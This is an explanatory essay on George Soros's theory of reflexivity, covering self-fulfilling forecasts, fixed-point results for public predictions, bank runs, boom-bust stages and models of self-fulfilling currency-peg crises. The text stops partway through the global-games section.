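# Soros's reflexivity and self-fulfilling predictions as a source of power

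## Predictions that help cause or prevent what they predict

Reflexivity is the investor George Soros's term for the two-way influence between a situation and what its participants believe about it. The usual example is a bank, whose survival depends partly on its loans and cash and partly on whether its depositors expect it to survive, since those who expect it to fail will withdraw their money. Currencies, elections and road traffic work similarly, to varying degrees, because people act on what they expect to happen and so change the outcome.

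Most writers on reflexivity have treated it as a problem for forecasters, because an outcome that shifts with people's beliefs about it is hard to foresee. Soros himself used the idea mainly to explain why markets are so hard to predict. But the effect of beliefs on outcomes might also help a forecaster. If enough people act on what the forecaster says, he or she may be able to choose an outcome, announce it, and let the reaction bring it about. This would look like remarkable foresight to an observer, though it might involve hardly any. Whether it is possible depends a good deal on the kind of situation being predicted, and sociologists and economists had worked out much of the relevant logic by the 1950s.

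### A sound bank and a rumour

The best-known case is a fictional bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948). In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, and much of its money is in forms it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday, a rumour that it is insolvent leads factory workers to queue at the tellers' windows, three days before their payday. The rumour is false, but no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, and the queue alarms other depositors, who join it. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton wrote that it would have lasted for many years without the rumour. He contrasted the case with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about it.

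A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people act on it, and would have been false otherwise. If a rumour empties a bank that was already bankrupt, the rumour was correct rather than self-fulfilling. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) proposes testing for this by changing the belief and seeing whether the outcome changes. The test is hard to run on real banks, because panic and insolvency both end with depositors queuing to withdraw their money. Biggs explains that economic historians instead check whether a bank's failure could be predicted from its earlier finances and outside shocks, and treat panic as a plausible explanation only for the failures that could not.

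Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflects the facts. That fits Merton's depositors, who do not realise that their own withdrawals are making the bank fail. But the requirement is too strict for the question of influence, because a prediction can fulfil itself without anyone being deceived. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound, but also that other people's withdrawals will make it fail, has good reason to withdraw money too.

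A self-defeating prediction fails because people act on it. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a route will be quiet. Drivers then switch to that route and fill it up.

### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928, twenty years before Merton's article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that effects of this kind make economic forecasting impossible. He reasoned that publishing an authoritative and widely read forecast sets off economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that he thought the problem affected predictions about the social world in general. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and it is not obvious that the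 adjustments would ever end.

In two papers published in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, argued that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. An election forecast, for example, may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them quiet. They then looked for a public prediction that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. Such a prediction is called a fixed point, and one always exists if reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

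The proof can be drawn in a square. The horizontal axis is the announced chance of some event, and the vertical axis is the chance that results once people have heard the announcement, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. People's reactions form a curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no chance is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no chance is above 1. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where they meet gives a correct public prediction.

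Suppose a traffic jam has a chance of 0.9 if the radio announces a risk of zero, and each extra 0.1 of announced risk keeps enough drivers at home to cut that chance by 0.05. Announcing 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.45, so the forecast is badly wrong, which is the failure Morgenstern had in mind. But a forecast of 0.6 is exactly right, because announcing it lowers the chance to 0.6. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one version that is correct once people have reacted to it.

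The 1954 proof assumes that people's reactions change smoothly with the prediction, but some people react abruptly. If every driver takes the motorway when the announced chance of a jam is below one half, and stays off it otherwise, then a low announcement guarantees a jam and a high one empties the road, so no announcement is right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think smooth reactions are so unlike social life that the 1954 result rarely applies. However, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can be accurate even without smooth reactions, though accuracy achieved this way is not always desirable.

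The objection has less force for bank runs anyway. A curve can miss the diagonal only by jumping down across it, as in the motorway case. If a gloomier announcement never makes failure less likely, the curve never jumps down, so it must meet the diagonal even if it jumps upwards.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct prediction exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the entire reaction curve, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If the level of trust changes,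 so do the curve and the correct prediction.

### When more than one prediction would be right

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. There can be several, and influence becomes interesting where there are.

Take a bank with three large depositors. A forecaster announces that the bank will fail with probability *p*. Each depositor, independently, withdraws with that same probability, and the bank fails if two or more of them withdraw. The chance that exactly two withdraw is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three do is *p*³, so the chance of failure after the announcement is

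R(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The forecast is correct when R(*p*) = *p*, which rearranges to *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0. The solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1.

If the forecaster announces 0.6, the chance of failure becomes 0.648. If the forecaster then publishes 0.648 and keeps updating the figure in this way while depositors are still making up their minds, the chance climbs to 0.716, then 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972, and approaches 1. A forecaster who starts from 0.4 gets 0.352, then 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028, and the chance approaches 0. The middle fixed point is unstable, since an announcement of 0.51 already yields 0.515, and the distance from the fixed point grows with each revision.

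Two forecasters could therefore face the same bank and the same depositors, one predicting certain ruin and the other certain survival, and each would be right if their forecast were the one announced. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, so the choice may be left to the announcer. The announcer can also steer the bank without telling a large lie. In the sequence that starts from 0.6, each forecast is off by less than 0.1, yet together they move the bank from an uncertain outcome to near-certain failure.

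*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if published. The paper is about how to reward forecasters. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting honestly, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a standard one, an honest report of 0.1 or 0.9 earns an expected score of 0.82, while an honest report of 0.6 earns 0.52. Among these honest reports, the forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid 0.6 but no reason to prefer 0.1, after which the bank would probably survive, to 0.9, after which it would probably be ruined.

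Other scoring rules break the tie. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, one can design a rule that keeps the report with the highest expected score as close as one likes to a fixed point. When there are several fixed points, however, the rule still favours either the lowest or the highest. They also consider a forecaster who ignores its own influence and simply refits each forecast to the latest outcome. Which fixed point it reaches then depends on where it starts. In their bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 drifts up to 0.9.

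Economists describe the same structure from the depositors' side. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing what they do, given what the others do. Merton's bank has two obvious ones, because depositors have no reason to withdraw their money if everyone else leaves theirs in, but would be foolish to leave it in if everyone else is withdrawing. A situation has multiple equilibria when more than one outcome would sustain itself if people expected it. In the 1980s economists studied a version called "sunspot" equilibria, in which an event with no bearing on the economy can change the outcome because people expect it to. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* treats that work as a revival of the ideas of 1954.

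Strategic complementarity makes this possible, meaning that an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it. Withdrawing money from a shaky bank has this property, but choosing a road does not, because a road gets worse as more people choose it. In the drawing, the curve for the road slopes downwards, so it can meet the diagonal only once. A traffic forecaster may therefore greatly affect where people drive and still have no choice about which forecast will turn out correct.

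Palacio-Vera builds a model around this contrast, with "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. When everyone is a tracker and the public fully believes the forecaster, any public forecast will come true. This holds even if no private prediction could have been reliable, since the outcome follows expectations, which can shift without warning. The result is more extreme than in the three-depositor bank, because here the reaction curve lies along the whole diagonal. It is also fragile, because on Palacio-Vera's account the forecaster in such a setting is limited by credibility. If the forecaster publicly predicts that seven eighths of people will cooperate, but the public discounts the forecast so that cooperation comes out at half the predicted level, only seven sixteenths will cooperate.

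### Knowing, causing and gaining

Being able to predict what will happen is different from being able to make a chosen thing happen. In the last example, a forecaster who understood the public's scepticism could have written down seven sixteenths in private and been exactly right. Astronomers know when the comet will return but cannot hurry it. Whoever started the rumour about the Last National Bank brought the bank down, perhaps without knowing anything about its finances or what the rumour would do.

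Being able to cause an event is also different from being able to gain from it. Merton's depositors together caused the bank to fail, and those at the back of the queue presumably lost their savings. Someone with a short position in the bank's shares (a bet that their price will fall, made by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later) would have profited without saying a word to anyone.

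An outsider cannot tell from a successful record whether a person is good at foreseeing events or at helping to cause them. Merton noticed that someone who predicts a bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start. The depositors saw the prediction and then the event, so they have little evidence against the claim. Profits are not much better as evidence, since a trader can make the same money by foreseeing a run or by starting one.

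## Soros's theory of reflexivity and the boom-bust sequence

George Soros began to form his theory as a student at the London School of Economics, where he chose the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor. Popper taught that nobody can prove a scientific law, because a law that has passed every test may still fail the next one. The economics Soros was studying assumed that buyers and sellers have perfect knowledge. He thought this contradicted Popper's view, and he sided with Popper. He then went into finance, found this outlook more useful there than his economics course, and published his own version of it in *The Alchemy of Finance* in 1987. Economists paid it little attention. In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, Soros (1994) told a conference of economists that he relied on the theory in his decisions, and that he found it curious that people took him so seriously but ignored his theory.

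In a 2013 paper for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, Soros bases the theory on two principles. The first is fallibility: participants can know particular facts, but their overall view of their situation is always biased, incomplete or inconsistent. A depositor can check her account balance, for example, but her opinion of whether the bank is safe depends on rules of thumb and guesses about thousands of strangers. Soros attributes fallibility to the complexity of the world, which forces people to simplify, and to the limits of the brain, which can attend to only a few things at once.

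The second principle, reflexivity, is that people act on their imperfect views and their actions change the situation those views are about. Soros (2010) gives the example of drug addiction in *The Soros Lectures*, arguing that treating addicts as criminals creates criminal behaviour. He also holds that reflexivity requires fallibility, but depositors who correctly expect a bank run can still cause one.

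### The cognitive and manipulative functions

Soros divides thinking into two functions. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, so the world shapes the mind. In the manipulative function, they try to change the world to their advantage, so the mind shapes the world. He chose the word "manipulative" to stress intention, and the function need not involve deceit.

Each function would be straightforward alone. A thermometer's reading depends on the weather, but the weather does not depend on the reading, so anyone who knows the temperature can work out what the thermometer should show. The weather is an independent variable. Soros says that when the two functions operate together, each deprives the other of an independent variable. For example, depositors' opinion of a bank depends on its condition, which in turn depends on what they do because of that opinion. He concludes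 that people cannot get all the knowledge they need for their decisions, and that the results are unlikely to match their intentions.

The same problem affects the truth of statements. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but "This is a revolutionary moment", an example from the lectures, may become true if enough people hear it and take to the streets. The facts can't serve as an independent check on such a statement, because the statement may have produced them.

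Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, points out that the manipulative function has its own feedback, which economists discuss less often. People learn about their own motives by acting, so a crash may change what a trader wants as well as what they believe.

However, Soros's argument about independent variables proves less than he wants. According to the New York Review of Books, the economist Robert Solow doubted whether Soros understood simultaneous equations, in which two or more unknowns depend on each other. Such equations often have exact solutions, and Grunberg and Modigliani's fixed points are examples. The radio's forecast of a traffic jam and the chance of the jam depended on each other, yet 0.6 was the only correct figure.

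Circularity alone therefore does not make an outcome uncertain. The equations must also have several solutions, be unknown to people, or keep changing. Soros seems to accept something close to this, because his 2013 paper names fallibility, rather than reflexivity, as the main source of uncertainty in human affairs. On his account, views and events influence each other without determining each other, and no one can write down or solve the equations.

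### Self-fulfilling predictions, paradoxes and thermostats

Reflexivity includes self-fulfilling predictions, but also self-defeating ones, such as a forecast of heavy traffic that leads drivers to avoid the road. Davis treats Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies as the special case in which the effects of people's actions reinforce what they already believed. Soros is also interested in how the changed situation then alters people's beliefs and leads them to act again. A stock-market boom can go through many such rounds, whereas the bank in Merton's example failed in two days.

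Reflexivity also differs from self-reference. "This sentence is false" is a paradox because it refers to itself. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. A banker's announcement that the bank is safe refers to the bank, and it may be true one day and false the next. Soros says that reflexivity creates uncertainty rather than a paradox because it unfolds over time.

A thermostat has both of Soros's functions, because it senses the temperature and acts to change it in pursuit of a goal. To distinguish reflexivity from this kind of ordinary feedback, Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, proposes two further requirements. The participants must be able to revise their own rules, and the system must be complex, with many different participants and reactions out of proportion to their causes. A trader who always buys when prices fall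 may, after some heavy losses, start selling when they fall. Anyone forecasting the market must therefore predict changes in traders' rules as well as the actions that follow from them. Traders face the same difficulty with one another, so Beinhocker agrees with Soros that they will keep making mistakes even though they can learn.

### Negative and positive feedback

In Soros's theory, negative feedback narrows the gap between what people believe and the facts, as when disappointing results lead investors to lower their opinion of a company they had overrated. This process can continue indefinitely and may reach an equilibrium where beliefs match the facts. Positive feedback widens the gap while reinforcing the current trend. It has to stop eventually, because the beliefs become so unrealistic that people notice, and then it often reinforces a trend in the opposite direction.

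Many loops of both kinds operate in a market at once and mostly cancel out. Soros calls these conditions "near equilibrium" and thinks ordinary statistics work well enough in them. Occasionally, positive feedback overwhelms everything else. Davis explains that past data give little warning of this because statistical estimates of risk need many observations of the same thing, but trading gradually changes the companies and debts that people are trading.

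The definition fits a boom better than a bank run. When the forecaster in the three-depositor example started from 0.6, the gap between the announced chance of failure and the resulting chance grew from 0.048 to 0.096 over the first four announcements, then closed as failure became certain. The process was self-reinforcing throughout, yet it ended with beliefs and facts in agreement. Someone trying to make a prediction come true would want this kind of process, but Soros mostly described processes that end by showing the belief to be false.

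### How a high share price can raise earnings

Soros set his theory against the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices reflect all available information about what assets are worth. He argued that prices always distort the fundamentals to some degree and can also change them. He complained that behavioural economists had studied only the distortion.

Companies can turn a high share price into higher earnings per share by issuing new shares. Suppose a firm has 10 million shares and earns $10 million a year, or $1.00 a share. Because investors expect it to grow, they pay $20 a share, or 20 times its earnings. The firm issues 5 million new shares at that price, raises $100 million, and buys another company that also earns $10 million a year. The combined firm earns $20 million on 15 million shares, or $1.33 a share. Earnings per share have grown by a third, so investors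 got the growth they expected, although neither business has improved.

The trick works because investors value the buyer at 20 times its earnings, while the company it buys costs only 10 times its earnings. If investors keep paying 20 times, the share price rises to $26.67, and the firm can repeat the purchase on better terms. But to raise earnings per share by another third each time, it has to acquire $20 million of earnings, then $40 million, then $80 million. Sooner or later it will run out of companies to buy. If investors lose faith and pay only 10 times earnings, the share price drops to $13.33. Buying another company at 10 times its earnings then adds nothing to earnings per share, so the growth ends because investors stopped expecting it.

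The buyers of the new shares pay for the improvement. If each business is really worth 10 times its earnings, a share in the original firm was worth $10 before the deal and a share in the combined firm is worth $13.33 after it. The original shareholders have gained $33 million between them, and the buyers, who paid $20 for each share worth $13.33, have lost the same amount. Because of the mistaken belief, wealth has moved to the original shareholders, who keep some of it even if the price later falls to its proper level.

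Soros took his model from the American conglomerates of the late 1960s, which grew by buying unrelated businesses. Soros (2009), in *Financial Markets*, says inflated expectations let them improve their earnings per share until reality could no longer meet those expectations. When the boom ended, the president of Ogden Corporation, one of the conglomerates, told him, "I have no audience to play to." Managers may exploit the process knowingly. London Business School, reporting on a visit by Soros, describes a theory by one of its academics that managers boost reported earnings, sometimes by buying companies, when investors are especially responsive to earnings surprises.

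### From boom to bust

Soros says every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In the conglomerate boom, earnings per share really were rising, and investors mistook the effect of acquisitions for better management. He divides the boom-bust sequence into eight stages, separated by points he labels A to I on a chart of earnings and expectations.

| Points | What happens |
|---|---|
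| A to B | Earnings begin to rise, but investors have not yet noticed. |
| B to C | Investors notice, and their expectations speed up the trend. |
| C to D | Earnings or expectations waver, which tests the boom. |
| D to E | The boom survives the test, and a setback in earnings no longer shakes investors' conviction. |
| E to F | Expectations run further ahead of reality, until at F people recognise that they are exaggerated. |
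| F to G | In a "twilight period", people keep playing although they no longer believe in the game. |
| G to H | The trend turns down, prices lose their last support, and a crash follows. |
| H to I | Pessimism goes too far, earnings stabilise, and prices partly recover. |

The simplest example in the 2013 paper is a property boom. The trend is that credit becomes cheaper and easier to get. Lenders can seize a house if the borrower fails to pay, and the misconception is that the house's value does not depend on how freely banks lend. Easy credit brings in more buyers, who push up house prices. Few borrowers default while prices rise, so lending looks safe, and banks relax their standards and lend more. Each bank's forecast that its borrowers will repay comes true partly because other banks make the same forecast.

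Debt is therefore at its highest when prices turn. Lenders then demand repayment, borrowers have to sell, and their sales push prices down further. Soros says these forced sales are why busts are usually much quicker than booms. He sees a similar mistake behind the debt crisis of 1982. Banks had judged countries such as Brazil by the ratio of their debt to their national income or exports. In the 1970s new lending improved those ratios, which encouraged more lending, until American interest rates rose and the bubble burst.

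The model allows only limited forecasting. Soros says the stages come in a predictable order, but that nobody can predict how long or how strong each will be. Negative feedback or government action may also end the process early. The model also can't predict whether a boom will survive a test. Soros thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 would be the turning point for what he called a "super-bubble", a long expansion of credit that began in the 1980s. He was wrong, because the authorities rescued the financial system and lending kept growing for another decade. In 2008 he got the general direction of markets right but lost heavily because his positions were too large to hold through the swings along the way.

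That flexibility also makes the model hard to refute. If a boom fizzles out at point C, Soros can say that negative feedback stopped it, and if it continues well past the expected crash, he can say that it passed another test. He accepts that his theory is pseudo-scientific by Popper's strict standard, though he thinks the efficient market hypothesis is too. Beinhocker judges the theory less harshly, arguing that a theory can have testable consequences without forecasting the future. He notes that Darwin could not forecast the evolution of species but did predict fossils in very old rocks, which scientists found a century later. In his view, the historical record seems to bear out Soros's stages. But Soros modelled them on the conglomerate boom, so that episode can't count as a test.

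### The 2013 symposium

Economists took more interest in reflexivity after the financial crisis of 2008, and the *Journal of Economic Methodology* devoted a special issue to it. The Oxford Martin School's *Soros and academics debate reflexivity and economics* (2014) reports that the editors invited 18 scholars to respond to Soros and that two workshops supported the project. One respondent, Beinhocker, directed the Oxford branch of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which Soros had founded. So not every respondent was independent of Soros, though several disagreed with him.

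One complaint was that the idea is obvious, or at least old. Hands (2013), in *Introduction to symposium on 'reflexivity and economics'*, opens the issue with a 1972 passage in which Morgenstern describes a "backcoupling" between economic theories and the economy. *Reflexivity unpacked* breaks Soros's theory into parts that other writers had already analysed well, including self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty. It also argues that he largely ignores the shared stories that lead many people to make the same mistake together. Soros agrees that he did not discover reflexivity and that both his principles are common sense. He thinks they deserve attention because economists worked so hard to keep them out of their theories.

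Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, answers that economists do not need a new theory. Standard models of rational choice can already describe these loops, using multiple equilibria and informational cascades, in which people copy others instead of relying on their own information. Guala argues that the problem is missing information, since both participants and theorists sometimes know too little to find the equilibria and the tipping points between them. The three-depositor bank supports Guala's view because its three fixed points can be explained without Soros's theory. But much of Soros's practical argument still holds, because a speculator who knows that a tipping point exists, but not where it is, cannot tell whether a push will start a run or only lose money.

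Soros concedes that his approach is still "very rudimentary" and that much depends on whether anyone can model the loops properly. This is difficult, in his view, because nobody can attach probabilities to the important uncertainties in human affairs. Others have nonetheless tried to model the loops. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, discusses a model in which traders expect either that prices will return to their fundamental value or that the current trend will continue, and switch to whichever rule has recently done better. A shock to the fundamentals can then grow into a bubble and a crash. Hommes also stresses, with evidence from laboratory experiments, that positive feedback can lead to "almost self-fulfilling" equilibria, where people's forecasts are nearly right even though they are not rational. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues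 (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, offer another mathematical model, with simulations that support the link Soros draws between reflexivity and large departures from equilibrium. These papers show that at least part of the theory can be made exact, but only by specifying how people revise their beliefs, which Soros doubts anyone can know in advance.

Soros's sharp division between the natural and social sciences drew the strongest objections. He had proposed that scholars stop expecting the two to share methods and standards, because people, unlike atoms, react to theories about them. Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, replied that reflexivity may not be confined to social science or need its own method, and that Soros had misunderstood some of Popper's ideas. Beinhocker argued that a subject's difficulty depends on its complexity, regardless of whether it is natural, social or artificial.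 By his definition, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is a simple reflexive system, and a market of trading programs may be a complicated one. In a note added to his paper, Soros conceded much of this. He still wanted the division in the short term, to weaken rational choice theory's influence on economics, but he admitted that it could do more harm than good in the long term and agreed that Beinhocker was right to study a spectrum.

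### Limits on foresight, and an opening for influence

Soros's writings support two different conclusions about power. The more cautious one follows from his claim that people's views influence events without determining them. He describes a slippage between what people intend and what they do, and another between what they do and what results. This limits control as well as foresight, because a person who cannot predict how others will react to a statement cannot reliably use it to steer them.

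Soros's account of his own trading mostly fits this cautious reading. He forms a conjecture, much as Popper's scientists do, and compares it with market prices, which combine other people's conjectures. A large difference is an opportunity for profit. If prices then move against him, he re-examines the conjecture, takes a loss if he decides he was wrong, and bets more if he still thinks the market is wrong. He says that this worked in markets where he could trade cheaply but failed in private companies, whose shares are hard to sell. An investor usually has more control over a private company than over a market, so the contrast suggests that he benefited more from correcting mistakes quickly than from having control, although the only evidence for this is his own testimony.

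In the 2009 lecture, Soros says that when he sees a bubble forming he rushes in to buy, "adding fuel to the fire". His purchases then help cause the rise he expects. How much they help depends on the size of his trades relative to the market, a question that matters most for his 1992 bet against sterling.

Soros's bolder conclusion is that a social theory can be wrong and still change reality in ways that satisfy its supporters, "at least for a while", whereas an engineer who gets the laws of physics wrong will build an aeroplane that doesn't fly. He joked that the alchemists, who tried to change base metals by incantation, should have turned to the financial markets, where they could have succeeded. His modern examples are Barack Obama and Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. He says that Obama shortened the recession after 2008 by insisting that the economy was sound,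 and suffered politically when the recovery fell short of his promises. Soros doesn't separate the effect of these words from that of government spending and low interest rates. He says that Greenspan worked in much the same way, but that his pronouncements were so obscure that they were harder to prove wrong.

The qualifier "at least for a while" matters more for some outcomes than for others. Someone who talks up a worthless share has to sell before the truth comes out, and so needs to know how long the boom will last, which Soros says nobody can know. But a bank that fails because of a false rumour does not reopen when people learn the rumour was false, so anyone who bet on its failure needs the belief to last only until the bank runs out of money.

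## How belief alone can break a currency peg

A currency peg is a government's commitment to hold its currency at or near a fixed price in another currency. A sound peg, like a sound bank, can fail because enough people expect it to. Economists disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone can cause it at will.

### How governments defend a peg

In an imaginary country, the government has pegged its currency, the crown, at one dollar. Lahiri (2014) explains that a central bank with a peg must be ready to buy and sell its currency at the announced price, so it always needs enough foreign currency in reserve. When people sell more crowns than others want to buy, the bank buys the rest with its dollars. If it runs out of dollars, it can no longer hold the price.

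The bank can also raise interest rates. People who fear that the crown will fall will sell it unless they earn extra interest for holding it, so a bank defending its currency has to offer that interest (Christiano, 2006, *Lecture #16*). Higher rates also make it more expensive to borrow crowns to sell them. But they hurt other borrowers too, which is hard for a government to accept when unemployment is already high.

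Whether a peg survives often depends on how much economic harm the government will accept to defend it. Ickes (2006), in *Lecture Note on Crises*, points out that Britain's foreign reserves came to 116% of its monetary base (roughly, cash plus the money banks keep at the central bank) and Mexico's to 120%, yet both countries lost their pegs in the 1990s. Either country could have used its reserves to buy back all of that money, but this would have left its economy with almost no money, so both governments stopped well before that point.

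A trader who bets against the crown risks little and may gain a lot. Suppose she borrows 100 million crowns for a month, sells them for $100 million, and pays 6 percentage points a year more on the crowns than she earns on the dollars. If the peg holds, she buys the crowns back at the same price and loses about $0.5 million. If the crown falls by 15%, she buys them back for $85 million and makes about $14.5 million. The bet is worth taking if she thinks the peg has more than about a 1 in 30 chance of breaking that month.

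If traders come to think that the crown has an even chance of falling by 15% within the month, the central bank must make betting against it cost 7.5% a month, or about 90% a year, to deter them. Few governments could tolerate that for long, even if the peg had been sound before traders lost confidence in it.

### When bad policy makes the collapse inevitable

In the oldest standard model, though, belief matters very little. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (Krugman, 1996) restates this model, which Krugman published in 1979. In it, a government prints money to cover its budget deficit while trying to keep its currency fixed. People don't want the extra money, so they exchange it for the central bank's reserves, which shrink until the government has to abandon the peg.

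Suppose the reserves start at $30 billion and fall by $2 billion a month. Without an attack they would last 15 months. After the peg breaks, the printing will cause inflation, and people will want to hold, say, $10 billion less of the currency. If everyone waited until month 15, the currency would drop suddenly as they all tried to get rid of it. Anyone who sold the day before would escape the loss, so everyone would try to do that, and the collapse would come a day earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date back to month 10, when the reserves stand at $10 billion, exactly the amount people want to withdraw. As Danielsson (2013) explains in *Currency Crisis Models*, nobody attacks sooner because the currency would then rise and the attackers would lose money.

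The deficit made the peg's collapse inevitable from the start, and the speculators' calculations only determined when it happened. The collapse looks like a panic caused by speculators because reserves that could have lasted another five months vanish in a day. A forecaster who named month 10 in advance would have predicted the collapse without influencing it.

### When belief decides

*Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld, 1984) describes a currency peg that could last forever but might still break. In the model, the government creates money at a sustainable rate. If traders expect it to keep doing so even after a run, they have no reason to start one, because a run takes money out of circulation and would leave the currency worth more. But if they expect the government to create money faster once the peg breaks, the currency would fall after a run, so each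 trader wants to sell before the others do. The peg's survival therefore depends on what traders believe the government would do after a crisis, and only a crisis would show whether they are right.

*Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995; journal version 1996) describes a simpler game with two traders and a central bank. Each trader has 6 units of domestic currency and can either hold them or sell them to the bank for reserves. Selling costs a trader 1 unit. If the traders exhaust the reserves, the peg breaks and foreign currency rises 50% against the domestic currency, so a trader gains 0.5 on each unit of reserves bought. A trader who holds gets 0 whether or not the peg breaks.

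| Central bank's reserves | Payoff to a trader who sells alone | Payoff to each if both sell | Outcomes that sustain themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (high) | −1 | −1 | Both hold |
| 10 (middling) | −1 | 1.5 | Both hold, or both sell |
| 6 (low) | 2 | 0.5 | Both sell |

With reserves of 20, even two sellers can take only 12, so the peg holds and each loses the cost of trading. With reserves of 6, one seller is enough to break the peg. He buys all 6 units, gains 3 and keeps 2 after costs. If both sell, each gets 3 units and keeps 0.5 after costs, which is still better than holding. In both cases, each trader's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does.

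With reserves of 10, a lone seller takes 6, fails to break the peg and loses 1. Two sellers get 5 units each, break the peg and make a profit of 1.5 each. Each trader therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, and selling is the better choice if he thinks the probability that the other will sell is above 0.4. If a prediction that the peg will break raised both traders' estimates of that probability from 0.3 to 0.5, both would sell and the prediction would come true, even though nothing about the central bank had changed. Chamley (2012) compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the stag only if they act together.

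Reserves of 10 lie in the fragile zone, the range of fundamentals in which a peg survives if left alone but falls if enough people attack. In this game, the zone covers reserves above 6 and up to 12. Outside it, a prediction about the peg can be correct but can't be self-fulfilling.

The zone also exists when the government has plenty of reserves and is deciding whether the defence is worth the pain. Krugman reduces several models of this kind to one comparison. Suppose a government would like its currency to be 10% cheaper, to reduce unemployment. Any fall that traders expect adds to the pain of keeping the peg, because it raises interest rates, so the pain is measured by adding the expected fall to the 10% and squaring the total. If traders expect the peg to hold, the pain is 10², or 100. If they expect a fall of 10%, it is 20², or 400. The government weighs this pain against the damage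 to its reputation from breaking its promise. If it puts the damage at 50, it will abandon the peg whatever traders think, and if it puts it at 500, it will keep the peg whatever they think. If it puts the damage at 200, it will keep the peg when traders expect it to hold and abandon it when they expect the 10% fall.

Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, attributes the problem partly to the government's inability to commit itself. The government decides whether to defend the peg after traders have formed their expectations, and by then it may prefer to give in. Traders have little reason to believe a minister's promise to defend the currency at any cost if they can work out what the cost would be.

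### How small disagreements remove the choice

These models don't explain why one of the two possible outcomes happens rather than the other. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), Morris and Shin argued that the second outcome came from an unrealistic assumption that all traders see the fundamentals exactly and know that everyone else does too. They instead gave each trader a slightly inaccurate private reading of the fundamentals. A coordination game with this kind of private error is called a global game.

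In a simplified version, a value of the fundamentals between 0 and 1 is the share of traders who must attack to break the peg. Below 0 the peg falls by itself, and above 1 it survives even if everyone attacks. An attack costs a trader *t* and brings in 1 if it succeeds. If everyone could see the fundamentals exactly, the peg could either stand or fall at any value between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that every reading contains a small error, that no level of fundamentals seems likelier than another beforehand, and that traders attack when their reading is below some cutoff. Call the level of fundamentals below which the peg falls θ\*. A trader whose reading is exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether most people's readings are higher or lower than hers. The share of traders with lower readings, who will attack, could be anything from none to all, and she has no reason to think one share likelier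 than another. The attack succeeds if the share is at least θ\*, which has a probability of 1 − θ\*. Since she is at the cutoff, attacking and holding must be equally good for her, so the chance of winning 1 has to equal the cost:

1 − θ\* = *t*, and therefore θ\* = 1 − *t*.

If attacking costs 0.4, the peg falls whenever the fundamentals are below 0.6. If traders' readings can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the cutoff for attacking is a reading of 0.61. A trader who sees 0.61 knows that the true figure is between 0.56 and 0.66. Four tenths of that range is below 0.6, so her chance of winning is 0.4, which is just enough to cover the cost.

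This is the only possible outcome, because traders with extreme readings don't need to guess what others will do. Anyone with a reading below 0.01 attacks, since there is more than a 40% chance that the peg is falling by itself. There are enough of these traders to break any peg with fundamentals below about 0.05. Traders with slightly higher readings can work this out, so they attack too, which breaks pegs up to about 0.10. Repeating this reasoning raises the limit to about 0.15, and then in shrinking steps towards 0.6. Similar reasoning starts from the highest readings, where traders know that the peg may survive any attack, and works down to 0.6.

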